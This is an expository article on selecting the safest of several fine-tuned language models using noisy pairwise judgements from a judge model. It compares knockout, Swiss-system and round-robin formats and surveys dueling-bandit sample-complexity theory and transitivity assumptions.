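# Staged elimination versus round-robin comparison for picking the safest model under noisy pairwise judgements

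## The problem: choosing one model from several with unreliable comparisons

Selection from noisy pairwise comparisons means finding the best item in a set when the only evidence is verdicts on two items at a time, some of which are wrong. The problem arises in sports tournaments, search engines and the evaluation of AI models, and machine learning researchers study it as "dueling bandits". The two classic methods are staged elimination and round-robin comparison. Staged elimination drops the losers as it goes, like a tennis tournament. Round-robin comparison compares every item with every other and adds up the results, like a football league. Elimination needs far fewer comparisons, but one wrong verdict can permanently remove the best item.

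A developer might fine-tune a language model, or train it further, with eight different recipes and want to release the safest resulting version. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, built such a set from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their training data mixed 90,000 ordinary instruction examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. One version was trained on all of it, and the other seven used some method of filtering the data or protecting the model's safety training. The researchers gave the versions prompts designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. A judge model compared two anonymous responses in random order and picked the one that was "safer and still appropriately helpful", or declared a tie, which counted as half a win.

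The other seven versions won between 57% and 88% of these verdicts on average against the version trained on everything. Two of them, made with methods called TOSS and SQSD, averaged 82.10% and 82.18%. The SQSD version did better on a set of dialogue prompts (84% against 79%), and the TOSS version did better on a set of harmful instructions (85% against 80%). Every comparison had the same opponent, so these figures don't show which of the two would win if a judge compared their responses directly. A developer who has to pick one version must decide which pairs to have the judge compare, and how often.

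### Why compare at all

The obvious alternative to comparing versions is to score each one by itself, for instance by counting its harmful responses, but such scores are sensitive to how they are measured. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, put 1,840 questions from four safety benchmarks to fine-tuned versions of four small models. They found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning changed with the benchmark and with the program that graded the answers. One grader marked many single-character, meaningless answers as unsafe. Comparisons also depend on the prompts and the judge, but they help with another weakness of scores, their coarseness.

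Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 distinct values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw both responses together, 3.9% tied. Picking the better response by direct comparison captured 61.2% of the possible gain over a random pick, compared with 21.1% when picking by score, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate these figures somewhat.

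People show a similar pattern. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with paid online workers, half of whom gave numbers while the others compared pairs. Workers asked which of two distances between cities was larger erred 17% of the time; when the researchers ordered other workers' estimates of each distance, the error was 46%. Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven tasks, though in a few the gain in accuracy was small. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise states that language models' pairwise verdicts tend to be more stable than their absolute scores and closer to human judgement.

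Each comparison yields one bit, which version was judged safer, so it doesn't show how much safer. It also doesn't measure absolute safety. If all eight versions became more dangerous by the same amount, every comparison could come out as before, and the winner might be unfit for release. So it matters that Chen and colleagues also measured how often harmful prompts drew an unsafe answer. The rate was 52.8% for the version trained on everything and 15.8% for their best version.

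Judges also pick winners when two responses are equally good. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four judge models pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores were equal for 85% to 93% of the pairs, but when they compared the responses directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%. In a second test, the researchers made the losing response more assertive, wordier or more flattering, which reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of the preferences implied by scores. So reluctance to call a tie, which helped Landesberg's judge when one response was better, is a drawback when the candidates are nearly equal. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which situation applies.

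The same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judge models compare each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and the judges' mean scores for the two responses differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so the figure comes from a stress test, but the last few candidates in a selection are likely to be closely matched as well.

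### The quantities involved

A candidate is one of the models the developer is choosing from, and n is the number of candidates. A judgement, or vote, is one judge's verdict on one pair of candidates, usually on one prompt. A match is all the judgements the developer collects on one pair at one stage, and the majority decides the winner.

The margin, written Δ, is the probability that a judgement favours the better candidate of a pair, minus one half. If the safer of two versions wins 60% of judgements, the margin is 0.10. The version that is safer overall can lose a judgement by chance, either because the judge is inconsistent or because the prompt happens to be one on which that version does worse.

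Because judgements are random, no procedure can guarantee choosing the best candidate. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard, weaker guarantee. The chosen candidate must win a direct comparison with the best with probability at least ½ − ε, where ε is the tolerance. The error probability δ is the maximum probability that the procedure fails to choose such a candidate. With both set to 0.05, the procedure must have at least a 95% chance of choosing a candidate that the best would beat in no more than 55% of judgements. Without the tolerance, a procedure that requires a clear winner would never finish if two candidates were exactly equal.

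### Three formats

In a knockout, the usual form of staged elimination, the developer pairs the candidates, drops the loser of each match and pairs the winners again until one remains. Each match removes one candidate, so a knockout with n candidates takes n − 1 matches. Eight candidates take seven matches, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final.

A round robin compares every pair of candidates, so eight candidates need 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 matches. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) points out that the number of matches grows with the square of the number of candidates, and argues for schemes that need fewer. Sixteen candidates would need 120 matches in a round robin and 15 in a knockout.

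The Swiss system, used in chess, lies between elimination and round robin. No candidate is eliminated, and each round pairs candidates with similar records so far. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) also uses the standard rules that no two candidates meet twice and that the strength of past opponents breaks ties. The organiser chooses the number of rounds. With eight candidates, each round has four matches, so five rounds take 20 matches, and seven rounds would be a full round robin.

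Sziklai and colleagues give 80 matches for a knockout of 32 players because, in their format, losers keep playing to decide the lower places. A developer who only wants the winner can stop after 31 matches.

### What one match costs

Suppose the better candidate of a pair wins each judgement with probability ½ + Δ. The match goes wrong only if its actual share of m judgements falls to one half or below, a shortfall of at least Δ from what one would expect. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than exp(−2mΔ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

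m = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

For δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3. A margin of 0.10 requires 3 / 0.02, or about 150 judgements, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 600.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. After m judgements, the share of wins typically differs from its expected value by about 1/(2√m). With 150 judgements, that is about four percentage points, well below the ten-point lead the match has to detect. Detecting a five-point lead with the same confidence means halving the scatter to about two points, which takes four times as many judgements. At a margin of 0.01, the formula gives 15,000 judgements for a single pair.

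The bound overstates the number of judgements needed, which a normal approximation puts nearer 65 for a margin of 0.10 and 270 for 0.05. Halving the margin still roughly quadruples the number. The developer also does not know Δ beforehand, so Falahatgar and colleagues plan with the tolerance ε instead. Their matching routine stops as soon as one side has a clear lead, or otherwise after about ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) judgements, which is 184 for a tolerance of 0.10 and 738 for 0.05.

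These numbers are larger than the 11 repeated votes that Yagubyan found were enough on average to recover a judge's 50-vote majority with 95% probability. That majority is only one judge's verdict on one pair of responses. Which of two models is safer depends on how they behave across many prompts, and repeating the vote on one prompt gives no information about the others.

At 150 judgements per match, the formats compare as follows.

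| Format | Matches, 8 candidates | Matches, 32 candidates | Judgements, 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 31 | 1,050 |
| Swiss system, five rounds | 20 | 80 | 3,000 |
| Round robin | 28 | 496 | 4,200 |

However, using the same number of judgements per match is a poor basis for choosing between the two formats. The best of eight candidates has to win three knockout matches in a row, and if each has a 5% risk of a wrong result, it wins all three only 86% of the time. In a round robin it can lose a match and still finish first. But a developer who can collect 4,200 judgements could put 600 into each of the seven knockout matches, enough to resolve a margin half as large. A fair comparison either fixes the total number of judgements and measures how often each format finds the best candidate, or fixes the reliability and measures how many judgements each format needs.

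### Three meanings of "best"

With noisy comparisons it is less obvious than it seems what the best candidate is. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every candidate i a single strength wᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵢ − wⱼ))).

The best candidate is then the one with the highest strength. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing, and the comparisons therefore can't determine an absolute level. The model also links the win rates of different pairs. If A beats B in 60% of judgements and B beats C in 60%, then A must beat C in about 69%. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) relies on this property to estimate all the strengths jointly from a sparse selection of pairs, whereas simply counting wins would ignore which opponents each candidate faced.

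A Condorcet winner is a candidate that wins more than half of its judgements against each other candidate. This definition doesn't require assigning each candidate a strength, but a Condorcet winner may not exist. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, none of the three qualifies. A Borda winner is the candidate with the highest average win probability against all the others. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that at least one Borda winner always exists.

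The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can be different candidates. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which candidate c beats every other candidate with probability 0.51, while candidate b beats every candidate except c with certainty. Candidate c is the Condorcet winner because it is favoured in every pairing. In a field of eight, though, b is the Borda winner because its average win probability is 0.93, compared with 0.51 for c. If wins indicate safer behaviour, many developers would rather release b.

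The preferences in that example have no cycle. They are transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C, and they rank c first, b second and the rest after. Transitivity alone therefore doesn't make the definitions agree. A stronger condition is needed, such as strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that whenever A ranks above B and B above C, the margin of A over C is at least as large as both the margin of A over B and the margin of B over C. The top candidate then does at least as well as any rival against every common opponent, so a Condorcet winner is also a Borda winner. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, and under that model the candidate with the highest strength is best in all three senses.

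### What the sample sizes take for granted

Most results on how many judgements a procedure needs rest on four assumptions, and the sections below test each of them.

We assume that votes are independent, as Hoeffding's inequality requires, meaning that an error in one vote doesn't make an error in another more likely. If judges tend to err together, as experiments suggest, 150 votes may provide only as much information as far fewer independent votes.

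*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) studies how to pick the best language model from duels at the lowest cost. It assumes that display order does not matter by setting the probability that model j beats model i at exactly one minus the probability that i beats j. It therefore does not account for the position bias of some judge models, which tend to favour a response because it comes first or second.

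The literature divides over whether to assume that preferences are transitive, so much so that *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) organises its survey of methods mainly by what each one assumes about preferences. Falahatgar and colleagues need strong stochastic transitivity, or a relaxed version of it, for their knockout guarantee. Gharat and colleagues assume only that a Condorcet winner exists, as does *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026).

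Choosing a model by pairwise judgements assumes that the judges are assessing the quality the developer wants. The theorems seldom include this assumption because they define the best candidate by the judges' preferences. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that models which clinicians ranked highly in blind comparisons could still fail often on harmlessness and accuracy. Collecting more votes cannot fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of which candidate the judges prefer.

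## Theorems for candidates that have a true order

The oldest results on this problem cover the simplest case, in which the candidates have a true order from best to worst and each judgement independently favours the worse of two candidates with the same fixed probability. For this case, *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) gives the number of comparisons needed to search, sort and select. Finding the best of n candidates with error probability δ takes on the order of n·log(1/δ) comparisons, with a constant that depends on how often the judges err.

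Doubling the number of candidates therefore doubles the number of comparisons, but that number grows only slowly as the allowed error probability shrinks. Cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.25% only doubles ln(1/δ), from 3 to 6. Ranking all the candidates takes more comparisons, on the order of n·log(n/δ), but a developer who will release one model doesn't need the full ranking.

### Dividing the risk of error among matches

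A cautious organiser might want every match of a knockout to come out right, with a total risk of error of δ. Each of the n − 1 matches may then go wrong with probability δ/(n − 1). By the formula in the previous section, this takes ln((n − 1)/δ) / (2Δ²) judgements per match. The total number of judgements grows like n·log n, faster than the 1994 bound.

The extra factor of log n ensures that every match is decided correctly, which the developer doesn't need. If the fourth-best candidate beats the third-best by mistake, the best candidate is still in the tournament. Only its own matches can eliminate it, and it plays at most one per round. Eight candidates play three rounds, so a risk of δ/3 per match is enough. With 1,024 candidates there are ten rounds, so δ/10 is enough.

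Even this allowance shrinks slowly as rounds are added. The tournament of 1994 avoids the problem by using more votes in later rounds. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) restates this tournament with votes per match growing in the proportions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The number of matches halves each round, so the total, in units of a first-round match, is n/2 × 1 + n/4 × 3 + n/8 × 5 + …, which never exceeds 3n. The risk falls quickly because tripling the votes cubes the bound on the error probability. If the best candidate has a 5% risk of losing in the first round, it has about a 0.01% risk in the second, and the later rounds together add almost nothing.

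For pools of a realistic size, though, the simpler rule of an equal risk per round needs fewer judgements. With eight candidates, a margin of 0.10 and δ = 0.05, it takes 205 judgements per match and 1,435 in all. An equal risk for all seven matches takes about 1,730, and the proportions 1, 3, 5 take about 2,250. By our arithmetic, those proportions need fewer judgements than an equal risk per round only in tournaments of more than 400 rounds.

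### How the cost depends on the margin

The 1994 bounds settled how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of candidates, but not how it grows as the candidates get closer. When the margin Δ is small, the upper bound is proportional to 1/Δ² and the lower bound only to 1/Δ, which left open whether halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons or only doubles it. Zhu and colleagues raised the lower bound and showed that the number must quadruple, however the pairs are chosen.

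A second paper by the same group gives the constant as well. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, show that as δ goes to zero the expected number of comparisons approaches

n·ln(1/δ) / D, where D = 2Δ · ln((½ + Δ) / (½ − Δ)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information one judgement provides on average about which candidate is better. For small margins it is close to 8Δ². At a margin of 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the expression gives about 37 judgements per candidate, a quarter of the 150 that Hoeffding's inequality gave for one match.

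Most of that saving comes from stopping a match once the result is clear. Suppose the developer knows that the better candidate wins 60% of judgements. Each vote for a candidate then multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A candidate eight votes ahead has odds of about 26 to 1, above the 19 to 1 needed for a 5% error probability. A match that ends at a lead of eight takes at most 40 judgements on average.

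The rule depends on knowing the margin. If the better candidate actually wins 55% of judgements, a match that ends at a lead of eight picks the wrong one about 17% of the time. In *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) raise the same objection to the 1994 procedure, which requires a minimum margin for all pairs to be known in advance. Developers usually don't know this minimum.

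### The KNOCKOUT algorithm

Falahatgar and colleagues designed KNOCKOUT, a knockout tournament with random pairings, for this situation. It uses the tolerance ε instead of a minimum margin, and the win probability may differ from pair to pair.

A routine called COMPARE runs each match. After r votes it computes a margin of uncertainty,

ĉ = √( ln(4r²/δ) / (2r) ),

and with high probability the true win rate lies within ĉ of the observed one. The match ends early if the observed share of wins differs from one half by more than ĉ − ε. At that point, the leader's true win probability is very likely above ½ − ε, so the leader is either the better candidate or close enough. Otherwise the match runs to the limit already mentioned, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) votes. The 2 inside the logarithm appears because the routine can err in two ways, by stopping too early or by ending with the wrong majority, and each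 gets half of the allowed risk.

KNOCKOUT gives each round its own tolerance and error probability. In round i they are

εᵢ = cε / 2^(i/3) and δᵢ = δ / 2^i, with c = 2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26.

The tolerance and the error probability both shrink from round to round, and however many rounds there are, the tolerances add up to at most ε and the error probabilities to at most δ. Each round divides the tolerance by 1.26, which multiplies the votes per match by about 1.59. But each round has half as many matches as the one before, so its total number of votes falls to about 0.79 of the previous round's, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The total over all rounds therefore stays proportional to n·log(1/δ)/ε², and no procedure can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

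The limits on match length often matter little in practice. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a first-round match may last about 5,150 votes, but COMPARE stops after roughly 160 if one candidate wins 70% of the votes. Only close matches reach the limit, and in those the algorithm accepts either candidate.

### What the proof needs

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the win probabilities. When A ranks above B and B above C, strong stochastic transitivity, from the previous section, sets a lower limit on A's margin over C. The stochastic triangle inequality limits that margin to at most the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both assumptions.

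The proof uses transitivity to bound the loss from a single round. The best remaining candidate faces one opponent. If the margin between them is at least εᵢ, the best candidate wins with probability at least 1 − δᵢ, in which case nothing is lost. If the margin is smaller, the opponent may win and eliminate it. The best survivor then ranks at least as high as that opponent, so by transitivity the eliminated candidate's margin over this survivor is no larger than its margin over the opponent, which was below εᵢ. The loss from the round is therefore less than εᵢ, whatever happens in the other matches.

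The best candidate might lose narrowly in the first round to a slightly worse one, which then loses narrowly to another that is slightly worse still. By the triangle inequality, the best candidate's margin over the final winner can't exceed the sum of the small margins along the way, and that sum is at most ε.

Without it, small losses could add up to a large one. Suppose a judge overlooks small differences in safety but always notices large ones. It might favour A over B in 51% of judgements and B over C in 51%, but A over C in 90%. These numbers are strongly transitive, but in a knockout B can still beat A and then lose to C, with each match nearly a coin flip.

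The algorithm tolerates some departure from the first assumption, but needs more comparisons. In the relaxed version, the margin of A over C may be smaller than the other margins by a factor of up to γ, and the number of comparisons grows with γ². Falahatgar and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm, for which the number grew with γ⁶. If γ is 2, the number of comparisons is multiplied by 4 instead of 64.

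They also tried KNOCKOUT on simulated data from the Mallows model, which break the triangle inequality. With ten candidates and a tolerance of 0.05, it returned the best candidate in every run for eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, it returned the second-best in 10 of 100 runs, but the best beat the second-best only 50.25% of the time, a margin well within the tolerance. The triangle inequality may therefore matter more to the proof than to typical results, although these simulations did keep a true order. If preferences can form cycles, the proof no longer applies, and the worst-case number of comparisons can grow quadratically with the number of candidates.

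### A guarantee for eight candidates

We calculated the totals below by applying these formulas to a pool of eight, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. These values require that, with 95% probability, the best candidate beats the chosen one in no more than 60% of judgements.

KNOCKOUT's published schedule allows up to about 5,150 judgements for each of the four first-round matches, 9,460 for each of the two semi-finals and 17,080 for the final, or 56,600 in total. Much of this total comes from using a schedule that works for any number of rounds. Over three rounds, its tolerances add up to exactly half of ε, so doubling each one would use all of ε and cut the total to about 14,000.

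A simpler plan splits both quantities equally over the three rounds. Each match gets a tolerance of 0.1/3 and an error probability of 0.05/3. If matches have a fixed length, with no early stopping, Hoeffding's inequality gives

ln(60) / (2 × 0.0333²) ≈ 1,843 votes per match,

or about 12,900 for all seven. The proof is the same as before, and so are the two assumptions.

For a round robin, suppose the developer estimates all 28 win probabilities to within ε/2 = 0.05, with a total risk of 5% that any estimate is further off. This takes

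ln(2 × 28 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,405 votes per match,

or about 39,300 in total. The developer then looks up each candidate's worst result against any opponent and picks the candidate whose worst result is best. The best candidate's true win probability is at least one half against everyone, so its worst estimate is at least 0.45. The chosen candidate's worst estimate must be at least as high, and none of its true win probabilities can then be below 0.40.

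This argument requires a Condorcet winner, but not a full order or the triangle inequality. The other seven candidates may beat one another in any pattern, including cycles. The guarantee is also stronger, because it limits how badly the chosen candidate can do against every rival, not only the best.

If the developer only wants the guarantee that the knockout gives, the round robin needs fewer votes, about 989 per match and 27,700 in total. It is enough that none of the best candidate's seven matches underestimates it by more than 0.05, because each of those matches also measures how its opponent does against the best.

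| Procedure | Votes per match | Total judgements | Assumptions about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOCKOUT, published schedule | up to 5,150, 9,460 and 17,080 by round | up to 56,600 | strong transitivity and triangle inequality |
| Knockout, equal split | 1,843 | 12,900 | strong transitivity and triangle inequality |
| Round robin, every pair within 0.05 | 1,405 | 39,300 | a Condorcet winner exists |
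| Round robin, guarantee against the best only | 989 | 27,700 | a Condorcet winner exists |

All four totals are worst-case requirements for a guarantee, so we can infer little from them about how often each format succeeds on ordinary pools. They also rest on the assumption that votes are independent.

With the previous section's fixed budget of 4,200 judgements, a knockout can use 600 votes per match. The same reasoning then guarantees, with 95% probability, that it picks a candidate that the best one beats at most 68% of the time. A round robin can use only 150 votes per match, which raises that limit to 76%. Both guarantees are too loose for a developer who wants to separate versions a few percentage points apart.

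### Linear and quadratic growth in a small pool

The number of judgements grows linearly with the number of candidates under elimination and quadratically under a round robin, but these growth rates are a poor guide to the totals for a pool of eight. With eight candidates, a knockout has 7 matches and a round robin has 28, yet in the calculation above the round robin needs only two or three times as many judgements as the equal-split knockout. KNOCKOUT's published schedule allows for more judgements than either round robin. At 16 candidates, that schedule comes to about 144,000 judgements, fewer than the roughly 203,000 for the round robin that estimates every pair.

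The knockout loses part of its advantage because near misses can add up over its rounds. It must divide the tolerance by three, which multiplies the votes per match by nine. The round robin compares every candidate with the best directly, so it only needs to halve the tolerance, which multiplies the votes per match by four. If the developer knew that every margin was at least 0.10, neither method would need to reduce the tolerance. The knockout would then take 1,435 judgements and the round robin about 6,900, nearly five times as many.

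The quadratic growth in judgements also comes less from the round robin itself than from fixing the comparisons in advance. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the developer decides beforehand how often to compare each pair, the total number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as n². Some pair will get no more than the average number of judgements, and that pair may be the two best candidates. In the 1994 model, the two best beat all the others equally often, so only direct comparisons between them show which is better. The developer must therefore compare every pair often enough to settle which is better, in case that pair is the top two.

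In the same model, picking the candidate with the most wins works badly. If the better candidate always wins 60% of judgements, the best of eight has an average win rate of 60% and the second-best has 57.1%. The averages are this close because the two candidates' results differ only in the match between them, and they get closer as more candidates are added. Falahatgar and colleagues saw the effect in simulations with up to 500 candidates, where a method based on average win rates fell further behind KNOCKOUT as the pool grew.

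Plans made in advance do much better under the Bradley–Terry model. A candidate's strength affects all its matches, so results against common opponents help to separate the top two. Ren and colleagues cite methods for this model that choose all their pairs beforehand and need on the order of n·log(n)/Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the margin between the last candidate chosen and the first one left out. For large pools, this is far below n². Whether a round robin wastes judgements therefore depends on how much can be learned about the strong candidates from results against weak ones.

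### Judging in batches

An adaptive procedure must wait for results before choosing the next pairs, which matters if human judges take several days to finish a batch. A round robin needs one batch, while a knockout of eight candidates with fixed-length matches needs three, one per round, since all the matches in a round can run at the same time.

The developer can collect votes in batches of 100 and check whether COMPARE can stop early after each batch, instead of after every vote. The guarantee still holds because COMPARE's error bound covers every possible stopping point at once. Batching adds at most 99 unnecessary votes per match.

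Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu (2018), in *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model*, worked out how the number of batches trades off against the number of comparisons when each judgement is right with probability 2/3. Their one-batch method compares every pair and uses on the order of n²·log(n/δ) comparisons. A procedure needs about log* n batches to keep the total proportional to n, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach zero (5 for 65,536 candidates). With a fixed number of batches above a small minimum, the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than n.

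Their procedure is a mixture of the two formats. With 1,000 candidates it would run roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of about 100 candidates, and from those a smaller sample of about 10.
2. Play a round robin among the 10 and compare the rest of the 100 with its winner.
3. Play another round robin among the few that beat that winner. The candidate that comes out on top is probably about tenth-best of the 1,000.
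4. Compare all 1,000 with this candidate, drop those that lose, and repeat with more votes for each survivor.
5. Play a final round robin among the ten or so that remain.

The samples provide a strong opponent early, which lets the procedure discard most candidates after a few votes each. The all-pairs comparison, which takes many votes, comes at the end, when few candidates are left. A pool of eight is too small for the sampling to be worthwhile, but the last two steps still apply. A developer could use one batch to drop the clearly worse versions and a second to compare every remaining pair. The bounds omit constant factors that matter with only eight candidates, so they don't show how much this two-batch plan would save.

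### Spending votes on the close contests

The bounds so far treat every pair as if it were as hard as the hardest. Ren and colleagues count the comparisons for each candidate separately, using Δᵢ, the best candidate's margin over candidate i. Under strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, their method for finding the single best candidate needs a number of comparisons proportional to the sum, over all the other candidates, of 1/Δᵢ² times ln(1/δ) plus a very small correction. They also prove a lower bound for hard cases that matches this apart from the correction.

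The difference can be large. Suppose the best of eight candidates has a margin of 0.05 over one close rival and 0.20 over each of the other six. The close rival contributes 400 to the sum and the other six contribute 25 each, for a total of 550. Treating all seven as close rivals would give 2,800, about five times as much. A format with a fixed number of votes per match therefore uses more votes than necessary on the easy contests.

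The same paper also covers choosing a shortlist. Finding k candidates all within the tolerance takes on the order of n·log(k/δ)/ε² comparisons, so under this bound a shortlist of four needs only slightly more comparisons than a single winner. The method picks a random candidate as a reference and compares the others with it. It sorts them into clearly better, about equal and clearly worse, then continues in whichever group must fill the remaining places on the shortlist.

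Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, go further and work out the best way to divide votes among pairs, assuming a strength-based model such as Bradley–Terry. Their algorithm estimates all the strengths after every vote. It then finds the pair, with one candidate inside the current top k and one outside, whose estimated order has the weakest support in the data. It shifts later votes towards the comparisons that would best settle such pairs, which can include comparisons with third candidates. It stops when reversing any such pair would fit the data much worse than the current estimate does.

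As δ goes to zero, the expected number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum, including the constant factor. The authors know of no earlier method that achieved this for models based on strengths, even for k = 1. The procedure has no bracket and never permanently eliminates a candidate. A strong candidate that is unlucky early on can recover, because the algorithm uses a small and shrinking share of its votes to explore all pairs.

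The benefit of this at ordinary error levels is less clear. In simulations with δ = 0.01 and k = 5, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than its rivals when the strengths were drawn at random from a fixed range. When the strengths were equally spaced, so that the range widened with the number of candidates, the algorithm needed more comparisons as the pool grew, but the elimination methods of Ren and colleagues did not. Goldberger and Rudi attribute this to their stopping rule, which requires more evidence than necessary unless δ is very small. In some cases, even a version given the best division of votes in advance did worse than existing methods. All the algorithms returned the correct set in every simulation, which suggests that their stopping rules are cautious.

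The authors suggest using the algorithm to narrow a field of language models before evaluating the finalists more carefully. A developer choosing for safety could use pairwise judgements to reduce eight versions to three, then run expensive tests only on those three.

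## Theorems for preferences that may run in circles

Suppose judges favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and favour all three over a fourth version, D. Suppose every match also has enough votes that the favoured version wins. In a knockout of these four, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If A meets D, B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C meets D, A beats B and then loses to C. The version the developer releases therefore depends on the draw, and extra votes make no difference.

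The developer wouldn't see the cycle in the elimination results. When A wins, it has beaten D and B but never played C, so it could win the tournament even if it would lose 90% of judgements against C. A round robin includes all six matches, in which A, B and C win two each and D wins none. These results reveal the cycle and rule out D, but they don't settle which of the other three to release.

The theorems below describe what a procedure can guarantee when preferences may form cycles. A later section covers how often preferences between real models form them.

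### A Condorcet winner that few would choose

As an earlier example showed, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ even without a cycle. They also differ when A beats each of B, C and D in 51% of judgements, while B beats C and D in 90% each. A is then the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average win probability is (0.49 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.76, compared with 0.51 for A.

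The case for B is that A's lead over it is tiny. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse a 51% result, and B is clearly safer than two versions that A barely beats.

The case for A is that the developer will release only one model, and judges favour A over every rival. A also stays the Condorcet winner if the pool gains more candidates that it beats, whereas the Borda winner can change. Suppose the developer adds two nearly identical versions, and A beats each in 90% of judgements while B beats each in 51%. A's average rises to 0.67 and B's falls to 0.66, so A becomes the Borda winner too, although neither A nor B has changed. A developer who trains several variants of one recipe could easily have such near-copies in the pool.

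Neither definition depends on how serious a failure is. A slightly careless response counts as one lost judgement against its version, and so does a response that gives usable instructions for a weapon.

In this example we would release B. With a tolerance of 0.05, B is acceptable even by the Condorcet standard, since A beats it in only 51% of judgements, while A's average is 0.25 below B's. If A beat B in 65% of judgements, B would still be the Borda winner, but its loss to A would exceed the tolerance. The developer would then have to decide which definition matters more.

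Finding the Borda winner also takes far fewer judgements here. By Hoeffding's inequality, confirming with 95% probability that A beats all three others takes about 61,000 judgements. About 550 are enough to identify B, if each version is compared with randomly chosen opponents about 137 times. A knockout with 150 votes per match and a random draw would pick B about 56% of the time, A 36%, and C or D the remaining 8%.

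*Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, points out that comparing candidates with random opponents reduces the problem to estimating one number per candidate, its average win probability. Finding a candidate whose average is within ε of the highest then takes only on the order of n·log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons. The result needs no assumption about preferences, so it holds even if they form cycles.

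### How much transitivity keeps the cost low

No such guarantee exists for finding a candidate that beats all the others. If the win probabilities can take any values, finding the best candidate requires on the order of n² comparisons. Falahatgar and colleagues, in the paper that introduced KNOCKOUT, credit this result to Urvoy and colleagues (2013) and Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014).

Researchers have therefore looked for the weakest assumption that avoids this drawback. Weak stochastic transitivity, the basic condition from the first section, places no requirement on the size of any margin. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, call it the weakest assumption under which an overall ranking exists. They think strong stochastic transitivity is often unrealistic.

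Medium transitivity is stricter than weak transitivity and looser than strong transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) illustrates it with an example in which people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.8. Medium transitivity then requires that they prefer A to C with probability above 0.6, the smaller of the two numbers. Strong transitivity would require at least 0.8, and weak transitivity only more than 0.5.

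Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, found that the cost changes between weak and medium transitivity.

| Assumption | If A beats B in 60% and B beats C in 80%, A must beat C in | Comparisons to find a near-best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | any share | order of n² |
| Weak transitivity | more than 50% | order of n² |
| Medium transitivity | more than 60% | order of n |
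| Strong transitivity | at least 80% | order of n |

Our own construction shows that a true order alone doesn't guarantee that a near-best candidate can be found with few comparisons. A candidate is near-best if no rival beats it by more than the tolerance. Suppose n candidates have an order that the developer doesn't know, and each one below the top loses 90% of judgements to the candidate directly above it. In every other pair, the higher candidate is only very slightly ahead. Preferences are then weakly transitive, and only the top candidate is near-best. To rule out any other candidate, the developer must find the one opponent that clearly beats it, which on average means trying about half the pool. Doing that for most of the candidates takes on the order of n² comparisons.

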